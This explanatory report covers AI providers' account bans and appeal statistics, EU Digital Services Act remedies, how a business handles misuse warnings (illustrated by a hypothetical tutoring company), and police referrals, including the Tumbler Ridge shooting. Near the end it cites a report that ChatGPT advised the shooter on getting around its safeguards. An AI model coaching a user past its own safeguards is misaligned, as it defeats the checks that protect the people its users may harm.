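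A fast rejection can also make users doubt that anyone reviewed their appeal. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a user who was apparently banned after some creative writing reports that OpenAI rejected the appeal in about 15 minutes and ruled out another. The user concluded that nobody could have read the account's history in that time. That is probably true of the full history, but a reviewer could have read one flagged passage. OpenAI stated in its European transparency report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against closed accounts. OpenAI could prevent this suspicion by stating in each decision whether a person made it and what they read.

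These complaints can't show how often OpenAI gets an appeal wrong, because they give only one side of each dispute and people who win their appeals have less reason to post.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. The first two rows below come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2025), and the last two from Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2026). The percentages are calculated from those rounded totals.

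| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

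In the latest period, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The most obvious explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes, perhaps because a new automated check banned people too readily. Anthropic may also have become better at correcting mistakes, if its reviewers read appeals more carefully or users found it easier to send useful evidence. Or reviewers may have become too lenient and let more attackers back in.

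A third possibility is that Anthropic banned a different mix of people. Someone banned for signing up from an unsupported country may be able to show quickly that they live elsewhere, whereas a dispute about malware depends on intent. If 1.4 million of the latest bans were of the older kind and had the previous half-year's appeal and success rates, they would account for about 50,000 appeals and 1,600 reversals. Appeals against the other 10 million bans would then have succeeded 11.6% of the time, and the overall success rate would have tripled without any change in how Anthropic handled the older kind.

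In its report for the first half of 2025, Anthropic listed only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. In the next report, it added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The success rate of appeals stayed low in the period covered by that second report, so the wider grounds can't explain the later jump unless Anthropic also began using them much more.

Delays probably explain little of it. Some reversals in early 2026 must have come from appeals filed in late 2025, but there were only 52,000 of those appeals. The published totals don't show which of the other explanations is right. It would help a great deal if Anthropic published separate figures for each ground for a ban, particularly if it separated location bans from misuse bans.

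### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed, so it leaves out everyone who never appealed. Suppose a company bans 1,000,000 accounts and 20,000 of the bans are wrong. If 10% of those users appeal and half of their 2,000 appeals succeed, the company reverses 1,000 bans. That is 0.1% of all bans, although 2% were wrong, and 19,000 users remain wrongly banned.

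The overturn rate in this example also depends on how many of the 980,000 correctly banned users appeal. The table assumes that the company rejects all their appeals.

| Correctly banned users who appeal | Total appeals | Overturn rate | Bans that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,900 | 14% | 2% |
| 1% | 11,800 | 8.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 51,000 | 2% | 2% |

The company is equally accurate in every row. Rejecting more justified appeals would treat people worse, yet it would make the company look better by lowering its overturn rate.

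The share of bans correctly reversed equals the share of bans that are wrong, times the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, times the share of those appeals that succeed. Anthropic's 42,000 reversals are therefore consistent with very different shares of wrong bans. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 90% of them won, there were about 93,000 wrong bans, or 0.8% of all bans. If 10% appealed and half of them won, there were 840,000, or 7.4%. Both calculations assume that every reversal was correct.

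The low figure isn't obviously more realistic. Opening a new account may be easier than appealing, and some people will assume nobody reads appeals. To estimate w, the company has to review a random sample of bans, including those nobody contested.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) gives users several ways to challenge an online service's decisions. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* contains the text of the Act's two articles on complaints.

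| Remedy | Who must provide it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services, which store users' information | Reasons for the restriction and information about how to challenge it |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Online platforms | At least six months to complain, free of charge, and a reasoned decision |
| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | Online platforms | An independent but non-binding opinion, free or for a nominal fee |

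Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software. If a complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't justify the penalty, the platform must reverse the penalty without undue delay. Under Article 21, the platform pays the outside body's fees if the user wins. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The user can still go to court whatever the outcome.

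These are good rules, but they may not cover most AI conversations. They apply to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public at their request. A custom version of ChatGPT published in OpenAI's GPT Store qualifies, but a private chat generally doesn't. If only part of a service qualifies, the rules apply only to that part. A developer whose public GPT is removed from the store therefore has a much clearer right to complain than Marta does when a provider bans her over a private request. It's less clear how the rules apply if a ban over a private chat also takes down the user's published GPTs.

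On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service". From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks and undergo independent audits, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. But Articles 20 and 21 of the Act apply to online platforms, so the search-engine designation doesn't by itself give a banned ChatGPT user access to an outside dispute body.

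Lawyers disagree about how far the Act already extends. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) leaves open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type, and that custom GPTs are its most platform-like part. If courts accept this, OpenAI would have to give reasons to many more users, but the right to an internal complaint would still depend on whether the feature counts as a platform.

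AI companies' reports show this uneven coverage. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, the developer forum and the Sora video tool. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai.

Neither account provides a usable error rate for bans. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one violation, so readers can't tell from its suspension figures how many people lost access. Its report for 2024 cites a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test, but that test didn't measure how many closed accounts belonged to innocent users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives headline totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but not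 for bans or appeals.

### What happens when platform users challenge decisions

Social networks and marketplaces provide far more data. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the 45.3 million complaints to very large services that had a reported outcome in the second half of 2025.

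Reversal rates varied widely around that average. YouTube reversed 9.6% of its decisions, TikTok 46.2% and the clothing marketplace SHEIN 93.5%. YouTube isn't necessarily the most accurate, since strict reviewers or many complaints without merit can also produce a low rate. Most of these cases concerned posts or product listings, so they're a poor benchmark for Anthropic's 10.6%. They do show that large companies often reverse their decisions when made to review them.

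Outside dispute bodies overturn decisions at even higher rates, but those rates can partly reflect default decisions. Maynard found that 85.5% of their decisions in that half-year went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't send the disputed material within 30 days, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 7,378 such decisions out of roughly 10,300 in a year. The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine. Including the defaults would raise the figure to 88%.

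Disputes about account suspensions fared worst. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible ones but reviewed the evidence in fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. The platforms often said they couldn't find the content behind the suspension, or sent something of little use, such as the user's profile description. The 35% might be unrepresentative, because the platforms may have supplied evidence mainly in their stronger cases.

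Winning also doesn't guarantee getting the account back. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a German dispute body where two of the paper's authors work. Its users got what they wanted in 69% of cases involving TikTok but in fewer than 7% involving Meta's platforms. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform corrected its decision after seeing the user's explanation, before the dispute body had to rule.

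An AI company could take that last step without an outside body by sending the user's explanation directly to someone who can lift the ban. If it also wanted independent review, it would have to preserve the disputed conversation and let the reviewer read it with the user's permission. Otherwise it would have the same problem as appeals over suspended social media accounts, which users formally win because nobody can check the facts.

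### What a good appeal needs

Marta's appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. Ideally, that person would read the conversation and the hospital's letter, then record their own judgment before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. The same model would probably repeat the mistake if asked to check again, especially if it was still given only eleven blocked requests and no explanation.

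The company should also commit to a deadline for deciding appeals. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which may be tolerable for a deleted photograph but is too long for someone who needs the tool at work. We assumed earlier that a suspension of a few hours does 0.1 units of harm to an innocent user and a ban does 1. If each further day of suspension added 0.1, a ten-day appeal would do about as much harm as a ban. A few working days is a reasonable target for most cases, with a faster route for people whose work has stopped.

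If the risk is low enough, the user should have limited access while they wait for a decision on their appeal. For Marta, the provider could use the cybersecurity-only restriction suggested earlier and let her retrieve her files. If it missed its deadline, it could extend that limited access automatically. It shouldn't give limited access to someone who appears to be planning an attack or uploading child abuse material, because a few more days of access could be enough for them to cause serious harm.

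The final decision should name the rule, identify the kind of evidence that mattered and respond to what the user said. "We accept that the hospital authorised this test" would show Marta that the letter worked. If the appeal failed, "the letter doesn't cover this server" would show her what was missing. If she were told only that the outcome was unchanged, she might appeal again with the same gap in her evidence.

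Lifting the ban is only part of the correction, because one mistaken decision can spread through several systems.

| What to correct | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Violation counts and risk scores | The next false positive looks like repeat offending |
| Linked accounts and organisations | Colleagues stay locked out because of Marta |
| Blocks on a phone number or safety identifier | Marta gets her account back but can't use the operator's product; OpenAI can't currently lift an identifier block |
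| Trusted-access status | A researcher has to prove their identity again |
| The "violation" label on stored text | The company trains its next classifier to repeat the mistake |
| Subscription charges | The user pays for weeks without access |

Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the case of a Romanian user whom TikTok had suspended for hate speech over a post. The Centre found that the post didn't break the rule. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike from the user's account, and TikTok did so.

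A successful appeal should also help people who never filed one. In the earlier example, 19,000 wrongly banned users were still locked out after the company had handled all the appeals. If the company learned from the 1,000 successful appeals that one version of a check had caused most of the errors, it could use its logs to find the other users banned because of that version. This could correct far more mistakes than making the appeal form easier to find.

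### Attackers appeal too

The main objection to generous appeals is that attackers can use them to regain access, learn about the checks and waste reviewers' time. In the earlier example, in which 1% of correctly banned users appeal, reviewers would face 9,800 unjustified appeals and 2,000 justified ones. If they accepted 5% of the unjustified appeals, 490 people who had misused the system would return alongside 1,000 innocent users.

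That is probably a good trade-off for ordinary misuse, because many of the 490 could have opened new accounts anyway. It would be a bad one if the 490 included people seeking help with a biological weapon, or if they regained verified accounts with fewer safeguards. Those cases need stronger evidence and a more experienced reviewer. Attackers can also forge a letter, so the reviewer should call the hospital on a publicly listed number rather than the one on the letterhead.

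The workload is large but manageable. If a person spent ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals, the reviews would take about 66,000 hours in six months, or roughly 74 full-time reviewers. Software could sort the appeals and settle simple location mistakes in the user's favour, leaving people more time for cases that depend on intent. A company can also limit each user to one appeal unless they have new evidence.

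Punishing people for bad appeals is risky, because an innocent user can easily file a weak one when the company hasn't told them what they did wrong. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process, for example by sending manifestly unfounded notices. Among very large platforms, Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in half a year, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. Some penalty makes sense for forged documents or thousands of automated submissions, but losing an appeal shouldn't count against the user.

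## What should a business do when its users misuse a model it rents?

Marta can't easily prove her innocence to the provider, which knows her only as a hashed label. The software firm that sells her the coding assistant knows her name and employer and could phone the hospital, but it may not know that the provider has flagged her. The firm also has more to lose than she does, because the provider can cut off the model its whole product runs on over one customer's requests.

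### OpenAI's warnings and blocks

OpenAI sorts requests into levels of risk. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the risky requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. If the operator sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can instead block a single end user when it is highly confident of a violation.

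OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. An app with 20,000 users that leaves them out is relying on every user to behave well. Adding identifiers takes little work, but operators can get them wrong. An identifier doesn't carry over from one OpenAI interface to another, so an app that offers both typed and spoken help has to send it with both. If the identifier is a hashed email address, anyone with a list of customers' addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A random ID that only the operator can connect to a name is safer.

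Visitors who haven't logged in are harder to deal with. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session ID for them, but a blocked visitor may be able to get a new one by starting another session. This is a good reason for OpenAI's advice that users should generally have to register. OpenAI adds that asking for a payment card or identity document reduces the risk further.

OpenAI's general rules differ from its cybersecurity rules on what happens after a violation.

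| | General rules | Cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|
| If the operator sends identifiers | OpenAI can block the end user | OpenAI may limit the end user temporarily, after human review and warnings |
| If it sends none | The organisation loses access if risky requests continue after a warning | The organisation may lose access temporarily |
| Meaning of the seven days | Usual time between the warning and the loss of access | Apparently how long the limit lasts |
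| Way back | OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier | The operator can ask support to restore access early |

The most likely explanation is that the rules cover different subjects. OpenAI says it may currently block identifiers over suspicious biology or chemistry, but describes its cybersecurity limits as temporary. If so, Marta should get her access back after about a week even if nobody reads the hospital's letter, while a wrongly blocked chemist could be shut out permanently. The operator could give the chemist a new identifier, but that would look like letting a blocked user open a new account, which OpenAI asks operators to prevent. The operator should get OpenAI's written agreement first.

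Staff can easily miss a warning email, so OpenAI also offers webhooks, which are automatic messages to a web address that the operator controls. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* lists one event for a warning and another for a deactivation, each carrying only a case number. The operator uses that number to look up the identifier, the type of notice and sometimes a reason. The case record described in OpenAI's *Safety* has no field for the deadline or the offending text.

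OpenAI's alerts about agents that may have misread their instructions do include a request number, so an operator can go straight to the request in question. For a suspected misuser, the operator may have to search that person's whole history. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dashboard released in June 2026 shows blocked requests by identifier, which can narrow the search. The operator should check an alert's digital signature before acting on it, since a forged alert would be an easy way to get someone locked out.

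### Other providers and cloud companies

Microsoft emails customers of its Azure OpenAI service once it has confirmed abuse above a certain threshold. Except in severe or repeated cases, the customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem and to stop it happening again. This is sensible, but Microsoft doesn't specify how many days the customer has. Customers who have turned off human review still get these notices, and probably get more mistaken ones.

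Microsoft also requires its customers to look for fraudulent users, at sign-up and afterwards, and to give people a way to report abuse. Anthropic offers similar measures mostly as advice. Its *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls committed partners "a second line of defense". The company suggests that they warn, throttle or suspend repeat violators, and that some of them limit Claude to a fixed set of prompts or documents. A tutor limited to the school chemistry syllabus would be of little use to a misuser, and would probably set off fewer false alarms too.

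Google may start by emailing Gemini API customers about what they are doing. Anthropic recommends that operators using Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, turn on private storage for prompts and answers. They should do this before the first notice arrives, because they can't recover text they never stored.

An operator that rents a model through a cloud company should reply to whichever company sent the notice. That will often be the cloud company. Microsoft, for example, emails its Azure customers about OpenAI's models. But the model maker's rules can still apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and it also covers those customers' users.

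The companies have no common deadline for replying. If a reseller takes three days to pass on a seven-day warning, the operator has four left. Before signing a contract, an operator should find out who sends notices, who has to answer them and by when, and who can restore access.

An intermediary can cut identifiers short. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that routes requests to many companies' models. According to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway forwards each identifier to the provider, even when Azure or Bedrock hosts the model, but for some requests it cuts off anything beyond 64 characters. SHA-256, a common kind of hash, is usually written as exactly 64 characters, so an operator that puts "user_" in front of it would lose the last five. A notice would then contain an identifier that doesn't match the operator's records, and a simple search would find nobody.

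### A notice arrives at a tutoring company

A hypothetical tutoring company has six staff and 20,000 pupils aged 11 to 18, and rents its model directly from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells developers not to process the personal data of children under 13 without zero data retention. The company therefore has zero data retention with OpenAI, but keeps its own logs for 30 days.

A warning arrives about one user identifier. Priya, who runs customer support, looks up the case and finds no reason given. She matches the identifier to Ben, who is 16.

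At 09:20 she stops the app from deleting Ben's conversations and login records. OpenAI probably hasn't kept the text, so her company may have the only copy. She saves the relevant messages where only she and the founder can open them. If the messages had included sexual images of children, she should have left the files where they were and called a lawyer, because copying them could itself be a crime.

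The log contains 40 requests from Monday night for instructions to make a banned pesticide related to nerve agents. None mentions a target or a plan. At 09:30 Priya turns off open-ended chat on the account but leaves Ben his exercises and saved work. She doesn't yet know whether Ben wrote the requests, and this restriction stops any more of them without disrupting his work much.

At 09:45 she checks whether someone has stolen the company's API key, the password its software uses to reach the model. A thief with the key could send requests without going through the app. Since August 2026, OpenAI has let customers see their usage for each key, so she compares OpenAI's count for Monday with the app's log. Both show 9,412 requests, which makes a stolen key unlikely. If OpenAI's count were thousands higher, she should revoke the key immediately, even if the app stopped working until someone installed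 a new key.

The login records provide a better explanation. Someone signed in to Ben's account at 23:50 from a device new to the account, and all 40 requests came from that device. At 10:00 Priya signs out every device and resets the password. But Ben could have borrowed a friend's laptop, so she keeps the chat off until she hears from him.

At 10:30, she replies through the appeal link in OpenAI's warning email, as OpenAI asks. She reports the unfamiliar device and the steps she has taken, and asks OpenAI to withdraw the warning. OpenAI usually allows seven days, but it could block Ben's identifier sooner if it became confident of a violation. OpenAI can't undo that block, so Ben could permanently lose his tutor over someone else's requests.

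At 11:00 she writes to Ben: "Someone used your account at 23:50 last night for requests that break our rules. We've paused open chat and reset your password. Do you recognise this sign-in? Your saved work is safe." The message doesn't accuse him, and his answer may help her work out what happened.

Ben replies at 14:00 that he was asleep and had used the same password on a gaming site. His word alone isn't enough, but Priya finds that the same device was also used to open two free accounts on the app. She suspends both, blocks the device and restores Ben's chat. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends using email addresses and device IDs to disrupt accounts behind child abuse material, and watching for offenders who return. The same method works here. She doesn't block the network address, because a whole school may share it. From now on, new pupils need a code from their school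 to sign up.

The following Monday, the day before the seven days run out, Priya checks the dashboard for new blocks under Ben's identifier. If OpenAI hasn't replied, she contacts support again and keeps a copy of both messages.

A business can't count on the model's provider to answer its questions about a misuse warning. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a company reports that OpenAI never answered its questions after a first warning in April. The company later lost its account and suspected that someone had misused a leaked key, but its appeal failed without an explanation. This is only the company's side, but it's a good reason to check the key on the day of the first warning, when the usage records are easy to reach.

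### What to send the provider

OpenAI lists the details it asks for when customers think it keeps blocking legitimate requests. Microsoft asks anyone reporting abuse to include evidence and the service information returned with the API call. An operator answering a notice can combine the two lists and add some items to protect the user.

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| The case number, organisation ID and safety identifier | The user's name, email address, age and school |
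| The request numbers, model, date, time and time zone | The user's other conversations |
| The provider's exact message and a short, redacted description of the requests | The full text, unless the provider needs it |
| How the operator checked for a stolen key or account | The key itself, passwords and login codes |
| What the operator has done about the account | Guesses about the user's motives, health or family |

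The provider can normally find the text from a request number. Under zero data retention, the provider may not have the text, so Priya might have to send an excerpt. Three or four of the 40 requests, with any personal details removed, would show what happened.

Operators should send the same kind of report when they discover misuse that the provider hasn't flagged, because each provider's checks may miss an attack that someone spreads over several products. Microsoft asks customers to report suspected abuse immediately.

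### The burden on small businesses

Priya spent most of a working day dealing with one stolen password. A developer who works alone could be on holiday when a seven-day warning arrives and come home to a product that no longer works. OpenAI also reserves the right to audit companies that serve children, so they have to be ready for an audit.

How a provider counts violations also affects which operators exceed its limits. If one user sends 50 forbidden requests in a day, that is 10% of the traffic of an app that handles 500 requests, but 0.01% for an app that handles 500,000. A limit on the share of forbidden requests would therefore be stricter for small operators, while a limit on their number would be stricter for large ones. OpenAI's general rules don't specify which kind of limit it uses.

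A small company can do some of the work in advance. OpenAI's child-safety guide recommends a written plan that names who reviews reports, who handles urgent cases and who can act against a user. It also points to free help, including the Tech Coalition's Pathways programme for small companies and Coop, an open-source tool for reviewing flagged material. Pathways focuses on child safety, so it would have been of little use to Priya, but Coop can also handle other policy violations.

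OpenAI could also make its instructions consistent. Its guide to identifiers tells developers to send a field called "safety_identifier" with image requests and calls the older "user" field deprecated, but its child-safety guide still tells them to use "user". A large company can ask its account manager which field to use, while a developer working alone may never notice the difference.

The most useful change would be for providers to put the request number and category in every misuse notice, which would have saved Priya from searching Ben's history. Providers should also pause the seven-day countdown when an operator replies, until a person has read the reply, and provide a way to lift a mistaken block on an identifier. They could also let operators send themselves a test notice, so that a company can discover, before a real notice arrives, that its warnings go to a former employee's inbox.

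## When should police, parents or other outsiders be told?

Priya settled Ben's case by writing to him and to OpenAI, and nobody else needed to know. If the 40 messages had described a plan to attack Ben's school, someone would have had to call the police as well as reset a password. Priya could have given them a name and a school, while OpenAI had only an identifier.

Companies tell outsiders about their users in four main ways, which differ mostly in who makes the decision.

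| Disclosure | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report | Lawmakers, in advance | A user uploads a sexual image of a child |
| Referral | The company | A user describes a planned shooting |
| Reply to a legal demand | Police or a court, though the company can challenge an invalid demand | Detectives get a warrant for a suspect's conversations |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | The company, if the user has linked or named someone | A teenager shows signs of acute distress |

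Most of the disagreement is about referrals, because no law or judge tells the company what to do.

### Child sexual abuse material

US law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law doesn't require providers to search for the material, though OpenAI and Anthropic do. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to police.

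In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image, and its total includes follow-up reports, so these figures don't show how many offenders there were.

The duty is fairly easy to apply because the evidence is usually an image that is illegal in itself. Most of Anthropic's reports came from matches with known material, but 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images and is more likely to make mistakes. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child, which reviewers often have to judge from what someone wrote. Because there is no database of known threats to match against, nearly all threats of violence require the same kind of judgment.

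### When police ask first

OpenAI normally tells users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or the notice could put someone in danger. In an emergency, it can hand over data without a warrant if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Police have to explain why they can't wait for the usual legal process.

OpenAI received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. Of the 794, 28 were emergency requests. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data for 1 of 10 emergency requests and 62 of 75 requests for the content of conversations. OpenAI may apply the emergency test strictly, or police may have asked about accounts it couldn't find.

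A referral has none of these outside checks, because nobody has asked for the data. The company's staff have to decide for themselves whether the danger is real.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. Reviewers had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.

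OpenAI employees disagreed. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police, according to Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. The people now suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered its user a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities, as reported by McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

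OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an "imminent and credible" risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI decided that Van Rootselaar's account showed no credible or imminent planning, so it banned her and didn't tell the police. She also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. Police already knew her from contacts over her mental health, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It discovered the second account only after her name became public.

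Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa two weeks later and, as The Logic reported, threatened to legislate if the company didn't change its practices quickly. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, replied to the AI minister that the company had already made its criteria for referring accounts to police more flexible. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

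The old threshold was too demanding because it required the danger to be imminent. When OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, the attack was eight months away. Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense only if the company will still be watching when it does, and after a ban it usually won't be. By closing the account without telling anyone, OpenAI lost the ability to monitor Van Rootselaar itself and denied others the chance to investigate.

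Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Police might have visited her, found no crime and left. But they could have combined OpenAI's information with what they already knew about her.

It's easy to promise a referral once everyone knows the outcome. A fairer test of the new criteria would mix the June 2025 conversations with several hundred similar ones, hide the outcomes and ask reviewers which they would refer. If they picked Van Rootselaar's and 300 others, the criteria would be much broader than OpenAI's description suggests.

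O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria began "several months ago", but OpenAI didn't answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. The date matters because if they took effect before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found hers in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the AI minister asked in March for a review of that kind, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year. Any company that loosens its criteria should review past cases under the new ones, starting with bans for violence.

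### The lawsuits and Canada's response

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in California from survivors, victims' families, the school district and the government of British Columbia. The province's premier blamed OpenAI for the newer suits, saying it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn, and that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers conversations with chatbots.

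OpenAI is right that a chatbot has no licence, but that doesn't settle whether the company should have a duty to warn. The better argument for one is that trained staff read the conversations and some recommended calling the police. That argument would hold even if Van Rootselaar had used ChatGPT only for homework help and never as a therapist.

In early December, a US federal judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The order doesn't decide whether OpenAI had to warn anyone, but the conversations should show how strong the evidence was in June 2025. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* notes an earlier Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar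 on getting around its safeguards. If the records confirm this, OpenAI will have to answer for what its model wrote as well as for not warning anyone.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would create crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short, and in September asked for a change to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

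### Recent referrals by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no earlier figure for comparison, and no count of arrests or charges. It also didn't disclose how many cases its reviewers considered but decided not to refer, so readers can't tell whether 200 is cautious or excessive.

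OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals help. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly told ChatGPT over nearly two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported this to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, which told the state police.

According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, the state police received the information on 16 June and arrested the farmer on 19 June. They believed he meant to kill the boy by 20 June. If they were right, a few more days' delay at any step could have been fatal. The arrest came before the third quarter began, so the case can't be one of the 200 referrals.

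A senior officer said that everything OpenAI reported proved true, but the physical evidence described in the report is weaker than that statement suggests. Police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, which they thought pointed to a planned suicide. The farmer denies meaning to harm his son. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on contacting the boy. Prosecutors hadn't charged him when the report appeared in September.

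This may well have been a good referral even if it never leads to a conviction. The threat named a victim, and the child's safety justified a quick check. It's harder to say whether it justified 54 days in custody, which was a decision for the Brazilian authorities, not OpenAI.

Anthropic has also made referrals. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts two from coverage in the San Francisco Standard, Gizmodo and The Next Web. In one, on a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and police hadn't arrested him by early September.

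About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and Anthropic told the authorities. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so both cases would meet almost any reporting threshold. They don't show what Anthropic does with vaguer threats like Van Rootselaar's, and Brinsa couldn't find a published threshold. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic said its process had worked as intended, but more than three days is a long time to wait if a man with a rifle really means to kill someone. The company should explain whether the delay came before or after a person read the messages.

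### What a lower threshold would cost

Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for violent content, and five of those users would go on to attack someone. A broad rule catches four of the five but wrongly refers 5% of the other 9,995 accounts, while a strict rule catches two and wrongly refers 0.1%.

| | Broad rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users referred | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless users referred | About 500 | About 10 |
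| Share of referrals that are right | 0.8% | 17% |

Switching from the strict rule to the broad one catches two more dangerous people but also sends police the names of 490 more harmless people, or 245 for each additional dangerous person caught.

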